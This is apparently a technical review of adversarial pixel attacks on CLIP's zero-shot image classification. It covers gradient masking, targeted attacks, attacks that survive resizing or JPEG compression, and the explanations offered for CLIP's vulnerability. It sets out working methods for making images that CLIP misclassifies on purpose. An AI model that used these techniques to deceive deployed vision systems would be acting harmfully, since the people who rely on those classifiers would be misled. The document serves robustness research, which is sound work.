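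Leaving CLIP's scale factor out of the softmax can also weaken an attack. Dong and colleagues write the attacker's loss without it, as do Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*. If the code follows the formula, the attack is weaker on most datasets but not on PCAM, which has only one wrong class. That would fit Dong and colleagues' results, in which accuracy falls to 0.08% on PCAM but only to 38.50% on STL-10. But CLIP barely separates the two PCAM classes even without an attack, so its margins there are probably small, and this simpler explanation may be enough by itself.

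A gradient that rounds to zero, as it can when the logits are large, is an example of a hidden or masked gradient. A test on MS-COCO, a dataset of photographs that usually contain several objects, may show this on the undefended CLIP. The score is mean average precision, which is high when CLIP ranks the objects in the picture above those that are absent. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* reports these results for two attacks of 100 steps:

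| Budget | Score under CW | Score under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.96 | 51.96 |
| 1/255 | 17.72 | 40.21 |
| 2/255 | 6.67 | 24.94 |
| 4/255 | 3.77 | 11.30 |

Accuracy on this task falls gradually as the budget grows, unlike in ordinary classification. This is because an attacker has to lower the ranks of several correct labels at once, and a ranking can be partly correct.

The PGD attack is clearly the weaker of the two against CLIP, although the paper introduces it as the stronger. Its loss, binary cross-entropy, treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and uses the sigmoid function to turn each logit into a probability. With CLIP's usual scale of 100, a similarity of 0.25 becomes a logit of 25, and the sigmoid of 25 is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient for a correct label is then zero, so the attack can only raise the scores of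 absent objects. This would explain the attack's poor results, but whether it happened depends on how the attack scaled the logits.

Half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32, can cause the same problem at smaller logits. Just below 1, the nearest 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart. In the two-class example, any margin above about 0.08 gives the true class a probability that rounds to 1, and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Software can avoid this by computing the softmax in 32 bits. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked chatbots that use CLIP to process images, they found that 32-bit attacks were stronger but slower than 16-bit ones. They therefore ran 16-bit attacks first and used 32-bit attacks only on the images where those attacks failed. They don't report this comparison for zero-shot classification.

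### The number of classes and the wording of the prompts

Adding class names to the list can make an image easier to attack but never harder, because the new names may include a closer wrong class and all the old wrong classes remain. If the images and their true classes stay the same, clean accuracy and true robust accuracy must therefore stay the same or fall. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 allow a rough check because both contain small photographs of the same size. After 100 steps of PGD at 1/255, about 11% of the correct labels remain on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.

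The number of classes doesn't predict accuracy under attack very well across different kinds of images. EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, has ten classes like STL-10, but CLIP's accuracy on it falls to 0.00% under the same attack that leaves 23.64% on STL-10. Without an attack, CLIP classifies only 42.66% of EuroSAT correctly, so its margins there are probably much smaller than on STL-10.

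Prompt wording mainly affects accuracy before the attack. Schlarmann and colleagues average several templates for each class and report 62.2% on ImageNet for ViT-B/32. The two other papers in the table report about 59%, and both give a single sentence, "This is a photo of a ...", as their example of a prompt. The templates probably account for most of the three-point difference. Under the strongest attacks, however, accuracy falls to 0.0% in one case and 0.04% in the other. These figures apply when the attacker uses the same prompts as the classifier.

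### Resizing, saving and compressing the image

For most datasets, Schlarmann and colleagues apply the perturbation budget to 224-by-224-pixel images, the encoder's input size. A phone photograph is much larger, and the software shrinks it before passing it to CLIP. An attacker who can submit a 224-by-224 file avoids this step, but one who wants to alter the full-size photograph has to include the shrinking in the attack to compute gradients for the original pixels.

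Shrinking a photograph doesn't necessarily make the attack harder. Suppose the software shrinks a 2,240 × 2,240 photograph by averaging each 10 × 10 block of pixels. If the attacker raises all 100 values in a block by one step, the average also rises by one step. The attacker can therefore reproduce nearly any perturbation of the small image in the large one with the same budget, except where values are already at 0 or 255. Real resizing methods usually blend neighbouring pixels more smoothly, so the match is approximate. The attacker also has to guess the resizing method and crop correctly, because a wrong guess changes the perturbation that reaches the model.

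Saving an image in 8 bits rounds every value to a whole number, which erases any perturbation that changes every value by less than half a step. At the budgets tested here, though, rounding is probably a minor obstacle. If the fractional parts left by an attack are random, the rounding errors mostly cancel out. If the margin is equally sensitive to all 150,528 values, the errors' typical combined effect on it is less than a thousandth of that of a full one-step attack. This estimate treats the encoder as linear, but an attack that has pushed the image well past the boundary can tolerate considerable error.

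PGD with a budget and step size of 1/255 may not produce fractional pixel values. Starting from whole values, it changes each by exactly one step or not at all, so an 8-bit file can store the result without loss. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* reports an average accuracy of 3.46% under this attack. Attackers therefore don't seem to need fractional changes, although this depends on whether the attack began at the clean image.

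JPEG compression is a more serious obstacle because it discards fine detail. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 values, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern. A random mixture of one-step changes alters each pattern's strength by about one unit. At a common quality setting, JPEG rounds brightness patterns to multiples of between about 5 and 60, so much of the perturbation will probably be lost. An attacker can counter this by concentrating the change in a few patterns. One-step changes that all follow the same pattern can alter its strength by as much as eight units, which is enough to survive the finest rounding.

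Both Schlarmann and colleagues and *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* describe evaluations that pass the perturbed pixel values directly to the model, without saving or compressing the image first. Their figures apply to an attacker who can do the same. They do not measure how often an ordinary attack would still work after a website compresses the uploaded image.

### CLIP often becomes more confident under attack

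*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* finds that PGD, CW and AutoAttack at 1/255 all lower CLIP's uncertainty on most of the 16 datasets tested, including CIFAR-10. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. In the two-class example, entropy falls from about 0.20 for the clean photograph to about 0.04 after a full run of the attack.

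With many classes, the cross-entropy loss can strengthen this effect. Once one wrong class is ahead, the gradient mostly raises that class's score, which widens its lead over the rest.

As a result, CLIP's confidence is almost useless for judging whether its answer is right. At an accuracy of 0.51%, nearly all of that confidence is in wrong answers. Changing the scale factor would not solve this in the two-class case, because entropy at any given scale depends only on the size of the margin, whether positive or negative. At any scale, CLIP is more confident about an attacked image with a margin of −0.05 than about a clean one with a margin of 0.03.

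## Targeted attacks and whether they survive a change of wording

The attacks measured so far were untargeted. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if CLIP's prediction is any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific one.

### Two ways to aim

Write c for the target. If the attacker knows the list of class prompts and c is on it, the usual objective is cross-entropy towards that class:

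minimise −log p_c over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

PGD then minimizes the loss instead of maximizing it. The loss falls when the target's score rises or the other scores drop. The softmax weights each competitor by its probability, so the gradient pushes down most on the highest-scoring one.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, use a simpler objective that ignores the list:

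minimise 1 − cos(φ(x+δ), ψ(c)) over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here c can be any text, and the attacker doesn't have to know which other prompts the classifier will use. But CLIP picks the prompt that scores highest against the image, and this objective does not keep the other prompts' scores low.

In this example, the attacker wants CLIP to classify the earlier photograph of a dog as "horse". The image has similarities of 0.28 to "dog", 0.25 to "cat" and 0.20 to "horse". The table's calculations use an illustrative cosine similarity of 0.8 between every pair of prompts and change the image embedding directly instead of the pixels.

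| Position of the image embedding | Dog | Cat | Horse | Distance moved | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.280 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0 | Dog |
| A short way towards the "horse" prompt | 0.351 | 0.322 | 0.293 | 0.10 | Dog |
| Further towards the "horse" prompt | 0.522 | 0.496 | 0.522 | 0.35 | Dog and horse tie |
| Shortest route to a tie | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.13 | All three tie |

In the second row, the similarity to "horse" has risen by almost half and now exceeds the 0.28 that "dog" started with, but "horse" is still in last place. The three prompts share a large component, so moving towards one raises the similarity to all three. With this approach, "horse" takes the lead only above 0.522. The smallest change that ties "horse" with "dog" raises "horse" by only 0.045 and lowers "dog" by 0.035, so both end at 0.245.

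Minimizing cross-entropy moves the embedding along close to the shortest route. It raises the score for "horse" while lowering mostly "dog" at first, then "cat" as well once "dog" has dropped to the same level. A real attack can only change pixels, so it can't move the embedding to an arbitrary point, but the two objectives still differ.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues recommend a variant for attackers who know some of the other labels. It also pushes the embedding away from those labels, and they use it for attacks without gradients. (The formula they print has the opposite sign on that part, probably a misprint.)

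### Success rates at 1/255 and 4/255

The similarity objective works very well despite this weakness. Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested it on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two models that extend CLIP to sound. ImageBind's image encoder starts from a CLIP encoder, and the model maps its other kinds of input into CLIP's embedding space. AudioCLIP builds on a ResNet-50 CLIP model, with further training on images and sound. The researchers took 100 random ImageNet images, gave each a random target label in the template "A photo of a {label}", and ran PGD for 7,500 steps.

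| Picture and label compared | ImageBind: label chosen | ImageBind: mean similarity | AudioCLIP: label chosen | AudioCLIP: mean similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture, true label | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |
| Clean picture, target label | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| Attacked at 1/255, target label | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| Attacked at 4/255, target label | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |

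Changing pixel values by one step (1/255) is enough to raise a picture's similarity to an unrelated label to about twice that between a clean picture and its true label. At similarities that high, the target usually scores above the other prompts, even though the attack does nothing to lower theirs. The similarity at 1/255 varied between pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on ImageBind, and the seven failures may be pictures where it rose too little.

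The researchers did not test 2/255, but the best possible attack there must do at least as well as at 1/255, because every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 2/255. A 100% success rate on only 100 pictures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3% for the attack. The attack ran for 75 times as many steps as the APGD attacks that Schlarmann and colleagues used, so a shorter run might succeed less often.

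These rates were measured on ImageBind, which is close enough to OpenAI's CLIP models that similar rates seem likely. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attempts the harder task of finding a targeted perturbation that works on many images. All the rates in the table apply to a classifier that uses the same template as the attack.

### Fort's "frog" that is also a "toad"

In January 2021, about a week after OpenAI presented CLIP, Stanislav Fort published what appears to be the first demonstration of targeted attacks on it, *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*. He used CIFAR-10 with the plain class names as prompts, and CLIP classified 87.37% of the clean test images correctly. He then chose a target class, computed the cross-entropy towards it and followed the gradient to adjust the image so that the cross-entropy fell. The target typically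 reached a probability above 90% in fewer than 100 steps.

Next, Fort replaced the whole list of labels with synonyms and classified the same perturbed images again. CLIP now labeled an airplane picture that he had perturbed towards "frog" as "toad". He also tried long descriptions that avoid the class name. An airplane picture perturbed towards "deer" matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", while the clean picture matched "vehicle that flies in the air". The attacks succeeded much less often with vague descriptions like these than with synonyms.

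Fort gives examples and general impressions, but no success rate over a set of images and no pixel budget. So we know that perturbations can carry over to "toad", but not how often they do, or how much less often they carry over to a description of antlers.

### Pixels against a written label

Fort returned to the subject in March 2021, two days after OpenAI had shown that a handwritten note could change CLIP's answer. In *Pixels still beat text*, he wrote the ten CIFAR-10 class names on paper and pasted images of the words onto the dataset's pictures. CLIP classified all 10,000 test images correctly when each carried the correct name, but it often chose the written name when that name was wrong.

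Fort then attacked the pictures with text labels and found that a small pixel perturbation could override both the object and the word. In one example, CLIP confidently classified a bird labelled "deer" as an "automobile". Adding the correct label had raised accuracy from 87.37% to 100%, but it didn't protect pictures from the attack. When Fort added another label to an attacked picture, the classification changed to match the new label, and a further attack changed it again to the attack's target.

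The attack's success depended on which pixels it could change. In the "automobile" example, the target reached 98% when every pixel could change and 96% when only pixels outside the label could. With the same budget, an attack confined to the label often failed. Fort suggests that the label's small area could explain this. An attack restricted to a tenth of the pixels has only a tenth as many of the margin's slopes to add up.

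Fort also cut out a "deer" label that he had perturbed towards "automobile" and pasted it onto new pictures. The word slightly raised the score for "deer" and the perturbation slightly raised the score for "automobile", but CLIP went back to naming the actual object. The perturbation's effect therefore depended on the image around it.

### Does the image "look like" a frog to CLIP?

Fort concludes from the "toad" and "deer" results that the attacked image looks like the target concept to the model, and that the attack isn't exploiting a quirk of one label. A more modest explanation is that "frog" and "toad" may have nearby text embeddings, in which case an image pushed towards one would end up near the other whatever it "looks like".

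We can work out what the modest explanation predicts. Suppose the attack moves the normalised image embedding by d. With the original labels, the lead of "frog" over "airplane" changes by d·w, where w = t̂_frog − t̂_airplane. With the new labels, the lead of "toad" over "plane" changes by d·w′, where w′ = t̂_toad − t̂_plane. If d runs along w, and w and w′ are equally long, then

change with new labels = change with old labels × cos(w, w′)

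Suppose the airplane starts with a lead of 0.08 in both lists. With two classes and a scale factor of 100, "frog" needs a lead of only 0.022 to reach 90% probability, so an attack that stops there has changed the comparison by 0.102. If cos(w, w′) is 0.9, the new comparison changes by 0.092 and "toad" wins. If it is 0.7, the change is 0.071 and "plane" stays ahead. A longer attack that gives "frog" a lead of 0.10 would make "toad" win even at 0.7.

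Text geometry alone can therefore account for Fort's success with synonyms and his weaker results with vague descriptions. For an attack to survive rewording, the differences between the labels have to point the same way in both lists. Closeness between the original and reworded prompts doesn't guarantee success, because two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are still 0.45 apart, several times the margins involved. Fort did not report the similarities between his prompts, so his examples can't distinguish between the two explanations.

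Taken literally, Fort's reading also predicts that an attacked image should have an embedding like that of a real photograph of the target. The ImageBind results suggest otherwise. Real photographs have an average similarity of 0.29 to their own label, an angle of about 73 degrees, while images attacked at 4/255 reach 0.87, or about 30 degrees. With those typical values, an attacked image must be at least 43 degrees from a real photograph of the same thing. The attack has moved the image's embedding across the modality gap towards the text embeddings. Fort's cross-entropy attack may not move it as far, because it only requires the target label to score higher than the others.

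Freiberger, Kun and colleagues found a similar displacement in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), using a much larger budget of 15/255. They altered a picture so that CLIP's ViT-L/14 would match it to many captions at once. The altered picture still looked like the original to a human viewer, but the cosine similarity between their embeddings was only 0.29.

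They also tested related words more systematically. For each of the nouns "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument", they targeted half of the more specific terms under it with a single picture, then measured the picture's similarity to the other half. With a few exceptions, the terms they had not targeted scored only slightly lower than the ones they had.

Another result weakens this evidence for Fort's view. A picture aimed at 25 random ImageNet classes also beat an average of 88.63% of the genuine photographs of each of the other 975 classes. A general shift towards the text region seems at least as likely an explanation as the related meanings Freiberger and colleagues suggest, because 25 random classes can hardly be closely related to most of the other 975. When the researchers moved the image and text embeddings closer together, the share of genuine photographs that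 the picture beat on its 25 target classes fell from 99.76% to 1.92%. A high similarity to a related word is therefore weak evidence unless unrelated words score much lower. However, a shift that raises every prompt's score equally can't explain why "toad" beat "plane", because it doesn't change the difference between their scores.

The best support for Fort comes from a system that doesn't use class prompts. Zhang, Jha and colleagues fed the embeddings of images attacked at 16/255 to a program that generates pictures from embeddings. A separate image classifier gave 64% of the generated pictures the target label and none the original label. When the pictures were generated from clean images' embeddings, it recognised the right object in only 42%. The attacked embedding evidently contains the target's meaning in a form that other software can use. But the attacked embeddings had an average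 similarity of 0.96 to the target text's embedding, so the generator received almost the same vector as it would have from the text.

The attacked image "looks like" a frog to CLIP in the sense that its embedding carries the meaning of the target text. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that CLIP represents the image as it would a photograph of a frog.

### Attacking several descriptions at once

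Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, put numbers on a change of wording, although for an untargeted attack. They altered photographs from six ImageNet animal classes to lower the similarity to "A photo of a {label}", and then measured the similarity to the true class in other ways:

| Measure of similarity to the true class | Share of images where it fell |
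|---|---|
| The template used in the attack | 100% |
| Descriptions written by a language model | 64.8% |
| Similar descriptions, compared with crops of the image | 28.6% |

One written description, for example, compares a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill. The 28.6% reflects cropping as well as wording, because cropping also changes the encoder's input.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues take these results to mean that the attacked images may not fool CLIP when the descriptions are richer. That doesn't quite follow, because the shares are not success rates. Like the similarity objective in the horse example, this attack ignores the other classes, whose scores also determine the label. Still, for about a third of the images, the perturbation lowered the similarity to one sentence but not to a fuller description of the same animal. That would be hard to explain if the attack simply hid the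 animal from CLIP.

Their remedy is to attack several descriptions together. A language model answers the question "What does a {label} look like?" several times for each class. To filter out false descriptions, CLIP's text encoder compares each answer with the bare class name, and the method keeps the five closest. With t₁ to t_M for the descriptions of the true class, the attack is then

minimise (1/M) Σₘ cos(φ(x+δ), ψ(tₘ)) over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

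The average of an image vector's dot products with several text vectors equals its dot product with their mean. The attack therefore still works against a single fixed vector, as it would with a classifier that averages 80 templates, and each step requires no extra image encoder computation. A targeted version could raise the average similarity to descriptions of another class, but it would need a term for the competing classes to avoid the problem in the horse example.

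Zhang, Huang and colleagues judge the attack by how useful its images are for training, not by how often they fool the original CLIP. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with images attacked this way at 1/255. They call the method SAFT and compare it with an earlier method by Yu and colleagues, whose training loss they reuse. The averages cover 15 datasets that neither method used for training.

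| Test | SAFT | Yu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 55.27% | 54.58% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1/255 | 35.35% | 31.50% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 30.06% | 28.89% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 4/255 | 8.65% | 7.13% |

The advantage shrinks from almost four points under PGD to little more than one under AutoAttack, the stronger test.

SAFT also did better than the earlier method with each of 13 prompt templates, including "a sketch of a {label}" and "a tattoo of the {label}". Its average accuracy across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 under PGD at 1/255 ranged from 50.0% to 53.4%, compared with 43.6% to 46.8% for the earlier method. If the researchers built a new attack for each template, as is usual in such tests, this shows that the defence tolerates different prompts, but not whether a perturbation made for one prompt still works when the prompt is reworded.

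It is also unclear whether the variety of descriptions produces the gain. Across Tiny-ImageNet and those three datasets, accuracy under attack averaged 50.26% with one description per class, 43.87% with three, 53.21% with five and 45.11% with ten. The earlier method averaged 47.1% on the same four datasets. A single description therefore gives about half of the improvement seen with five, while three or ten do worse than the template.

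## Why small pixel changes move the embedding so far

The attacks described so far all rely on the image encoder turning a change of one or two steps per pixel value into an embedding movement large enough to wipe out the margin. The proposed explanations can be written as four premises:

- The effects of many tiny pixel changes on the margin add up.
- CLIP's similarities to different prompts lie close together, so a small shift can reorder them.
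- Training favours any pattern that helps to predict the caption, including faint ones that people don't see, and has no penalty for reacting strongly to them.
- The modality gap makes comparisons between images and texts less stable.

The best-supported explanation is that small changes add up. The evidence is weakest for the modality gap as a cause of failure under pixel attacks.

### Many small changes add up

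To first order, an attack can lower the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so an average absolute slope of about 0.00005 is enough to erase the dog photograph's margin of 0.03 at 1/255. More generally, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that if the attacker's budget caps the ℓp norm of the perturbation at ε, the loss can rise by about ε times the ℓq norm of its gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ∞ budget, q is 1, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values.

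Random noise of the same size does far less because its effects mostly cancel. Suppose all 150,528 slopes have the same size, about 0.00005, and noise moves each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and +ε. Roughly half of the changes raise the margin and half lower it. The typical total then grows with the square root of the number of values:

typical change = ε × 0.00005 × √(150,528/3) ≈ 0.00004

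The 3 comes from the average square of such a random change, which is ε²/3. The attack moves the margin by 0.03, about 670 times as far as the random change typically does. In a real encoder the slopes are uneven, and the ratio is smaller if a few large slopes dominate.

An attacker can change more values in a larger image, and the effects of those changes add up. A neuron with d inputs usually starts training with weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps its output at about the same size for any d. The absolute values of its weights then sum to about d/√d, or √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of networks, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient also grows as √d at the start of training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training, though strong regularisation weakened it. A 224-by-224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32-by-32 image, so the predicted damage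 at a fixed budget is seven times as large.

Comparing FGSM with PGD tests the linear estimate. A single sign step is the best possible attack on a linear function, so any further damage from PGD must come from the encoder's curvature. Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, ran both attacks on seven ImageNet classifiers at 1/255. For a ResNet-50 trained on labels, one step lowered accuracy from 76.71% to 11.53%, and 40 steps of PGD lowered it to 0.65%. The single step thus produced 86% of the drop caused by PGD, and this share ranged from 70% to 92% across the seven models. None of them was a CLIP model, but the linear estimate seems to account for most of the lost accuracy at this budget.

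This premise gives the slopes that would be enough for small pixel changes to move the embedding far, but it doesn't explain why the encoder has them. An encoder with slopes ten times smaller would withstand the same attack on the same number of pixels, and adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP suggest that the architecture allows this. The theorem about the start of training concerns networks with ReLU activations, so it doesn't apply to CLIP's Vision Transformers.

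Nor does an attack on CLIP need 150,528 separate values. Schlarmann and colleagues needed only 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

### The similarities lie close together

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 images and their captions with CLIP and compared every pair within each group. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 between two images and 0.51 between two captions, although most pairs were unrelated. Independent random directions would average about zero. Class prompts written from the same template share most of their words, so they are probably closer together than these captions.

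The scale factor helps to explain why training leaves the margins small. Suppose an image's true caption leads each of the other 32,767 captions in the batch by Δ. With a scale of 100, the image's contribution to the loss is

log(1 + 32,767·e^(−100Δ))

| Lead over every other caption (Δ) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.00007 |

CLIP's large scale factor lets it fit its training data with small differences in similarity. Once the correct caption's similarity to the image exceeds that of every other caption by about 0.15, a larger margin barely reduces the loss. Against a single incorrect caption, a margin of 0.05 already brings the loss below 0.01.

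*On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) offers a possible, related explanation for CLIP's sensitivity to wording. CLIP's embeddings concentrate on a thin, off-centre shell, so a minor rewording may be enough to push a text embedding across a decision boundary. This explanation concerns changes to text, not pixels.

The size of a margin matters only relative to how far the embedding moves. An average similarity of 0.47 between images implies that nearly half of the squared length of a typical image embedding is common to all images. This common part shrinks the margins because it takes up length without helping to tell classes apart. But it shrinks the movements of the normalised embedding by the same factor, so it doesn't help the attacker. Low similarities and small margins therefore partly reflect how the embeddings are scaled.

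A better measure compares the distances between classes with the distances within them. Gupta and colleagues did this for two ResNet-50 models trained on CIFAR-10 with contrastive losses. The first model's training used labels to pull together all images of the same class. The second used SimCLR, which needs no labels or captions. It treats two altered copies of one photograph as a match and every other photograph as a mismatch. The average distance between classes was 1.98 times the average distance within them for the model trained with labels, and 1.19 times for the SimCLR model.

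Under AutoAttack at 1/255, accuracy was 24.3% for the model trained with labels and 13.7% for the one trained with SimCLR. Better separation may well have helped, but the better-separated model, the one trained with labels, still lost about three quarters of its 95.5% clean accuracy.

### Patterns that predict the caption but that people don't see

OpenAI altered CLIP's training images only by cropping them, so CLIP can lower its training loss by learning any pattern that survives cropping and helps pick out the right caption. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that ordinary datasets contain many such patterns too faint for people to notice.

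They define a feature f as any function that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the definitions are

- useful: the average of y·f(x) is above zero
- robustly useful: the average of y·f(x+δ) stays above zero even when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each image.

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the correct label on clean images, but a small adversarial perturbation can break that correlation. Standard training doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones, because robustness doesn't affect accuracy on clean images.

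Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two classes whose inputs follow bell curves. In the simplest case, the most accurate classifier weights each pattern by its class average divided by its variance. The numbers below are invented to show the consequence of this weighting.

| Pattern | Average in class A | Average in class B | Standard deviation | Weight | Contribution for a typical A image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
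| Visible | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Faint | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.005 | 400 | 4 |

The two patterns are equally informative, so each contributes 4 to the score. A positive total means class A. Lowering the faint pattern by 0.02 reduces the total from 8 to 0, while the same change to the visible pattern reduces it by only 0.08. A classifier that ignored the faint pattern would be much harder to attack, but its clean accuracy would fall from 99.8% to 97.7%. This gives a reason, missing from the linear account, for the encoder to have steep slopes, since they can make it more accurate.

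The main experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tests whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about classes:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class as the target, say "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes a standard classifier predict "cat".
3. Relabel the image "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new classifier on the result, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

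When Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets at random, the new classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every class had a fixed target, so all the dogs might be labeled "cats". A classifier that learned from the visible objects would then get the test images wrong, but the new classifier still reached 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms can produce adversarial examples too.

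It is less clear whether this applies to contrastive training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered unrelated pictures until a supervised classifier's internal representation of them matched that of real training images. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they treated the altered pictures as containing only the classifier's non-robust features. They then trained new models on these pictures by several methods and divided each model's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on ordinary images.

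| Training images | Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust features only | Contrastive (SimCLR) | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Non-robust features only | Contrastive (SimCLR) | 0.433 | 0.074 |
| Non-robust features only | Supervised | – | 0.645 |

The 0.074 may be a misprint, because the paper gives 0.134 as the lowest score of any method in that row, but either value is very low. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. In line with this, attacks on a supervised ResNet-50 worked well on other supervised architectures but poorly on a ResNet-50 trained contrastively.

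This is a serious objection to assuming that CLIP must rely on the patterns Ilyas and colleagues found, but it is weaker evidence that CLIP relies on no such patterns. SimCLR's training alters the brightness and contrast of every image, which may make faint patterns useless for matching two copies of the same image, whereas CLIP's training only crops images. Captions also often name the object, so CLIP's training signal resembles labels more than SimCLR's does.

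A direct test would repeat the relabelling experiment with captions. Researchers would perturb each training image until CLIP preferred a wrong caption, pair the image with that caption, and train a second CLIP model on these pairs. If the second model classified unperturbed photographs well above chance, Ilyas and colleagues' explanation would extend to CLIP.

Li and colleagues also doubt that the data alone is responsible. They trained ordinary classifiers on images containing only robust features. If non-robust features were the whole problem, these classifiers should have been robust, but under AutoAttack at 4/255, the supervised models kept 12.37% accuracy in one test and 3.52% in another.

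*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that some of these patterns look meaningless on their own but are entangled with visible features, while others are pure artefacts of the dataset. Entangled patterns would fit Fort's finding that an image perturbed towards "frog" also counted as a "toad".

CLIP's embedding responds to changes with no visible meaning. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, attacked four other image classifiers and then embedded the attacked images with CLIP. The embeddings shifted in a fairly consistent direction. Using only an image's distance to the expected end point of that shift, they could rank a random image attacked with FGSM at 8/255 as more suspicious than a random clean one 94% of the time, compared with 66% for CW attacks. CLIP may simply have learned what a noisy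 picture looks like from captions that mention noise, so the consistent shift doesn't show that the patterns predict captions.

### How the modality gap forms

Liang and colleagues measured the gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding. It was 0.82 for CLIP, whose embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1. They found that the gap exists before any training. An encoder with random weights sends all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Different random weights give different cones, so the embeddings from CLIP's two encoders start in separate places.

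Training leaves a gap between image and caption embeddings, even though the contrastive loss would be lowest if every image embedding coincided with that of its caption. The loss can get very close to its minimum without closing the gap, because an image only has to be closer to its own caption than to the others. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) explain how gradient descent ends up at such a solution in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*

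During training each image divides a probability of 1 among all the captions in the batch. Write Sᵢ for the total probability that caption i receives from all the images. The loss pulls the caption towards its own image and pushes it away from every image in proportion to the probability it receives. When both groups are tightly clustered, the net movement towards the images is roughly

movement of caption i along the gap ∝ (1 − Sᵢ) × (distance between the groups)

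At first, captions on the side nearer the images receive more than their share of the probability, so their Sᵢ is above 1 and they move back, while captions on the far side receive less and move forward. Chowers and colleagues prove that this flattens each group along the direction of the gap if the groups start out small compared with the distance between them. This starting condition held when they checked it on 50 random initialisations of a ViT-B/32 CLIP model.

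Once the groups are flat, all captions sit at the same position along the gap. If every Sᵢ also equals 1, the formula gives no movement in that direction. Training can still line up images with their captions in the remaining directions, and the loss falls almost to zero. A second theorem shows that the result is a constant offset between the groups, at right angles to all the differences within them. The theorem's condition on Sᵢ held approximately in the later stages of small simulations. In real trained models, the offset is only approximately at right angles to those differences.

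### What closing the gap changes

The right angle makes it possible to close the gap without changing any label. Let v be a vector at right angles to every difference between prompts, so that v·t̂ₖ has the same value for all k. Shifting every prompt by αv, for any number α, gives

u·(t̂ₖ + αv) = u·t̂ₖ + α·u·v

The last term doesn't depend on k, so every prompt's score changes by the same amount. The shifted prompts also all have the same length, so their order stays the same under cosine similarity. Chowers and colleagues prove the equivalent result for distances. Because the real gap is not exactly at right angles, they first remove the part of it that lies along the main directions in which the texts differ.

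Closing the gap does make labels less sensitive to noise in the prompt embeddings. Take two prompts and let z be the image embedding measured from the midpoint between them. If random noise with standard deviation σ hits every entry of both prompts, it changes the difference between them by a random vector η. The image keeps its label as long as

w·z + η·z > 0

The noise term η·z has standard deviation √2·σ·‖z‖. Moving the image towards the prompts in a direction perpendicular to w shortens z but leaves w·z unchanged, so the noise has less effect.

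In the dog photograph example, with a cosine of 0.8 between the two prompts, z has a length of 1.17. Removing a gap of 0.82 would shorten it to about 0.84. With σ = 0.01 and a margin of 0.03, the chance that noise flips the label would fall from about 3.5% to 0.6%.

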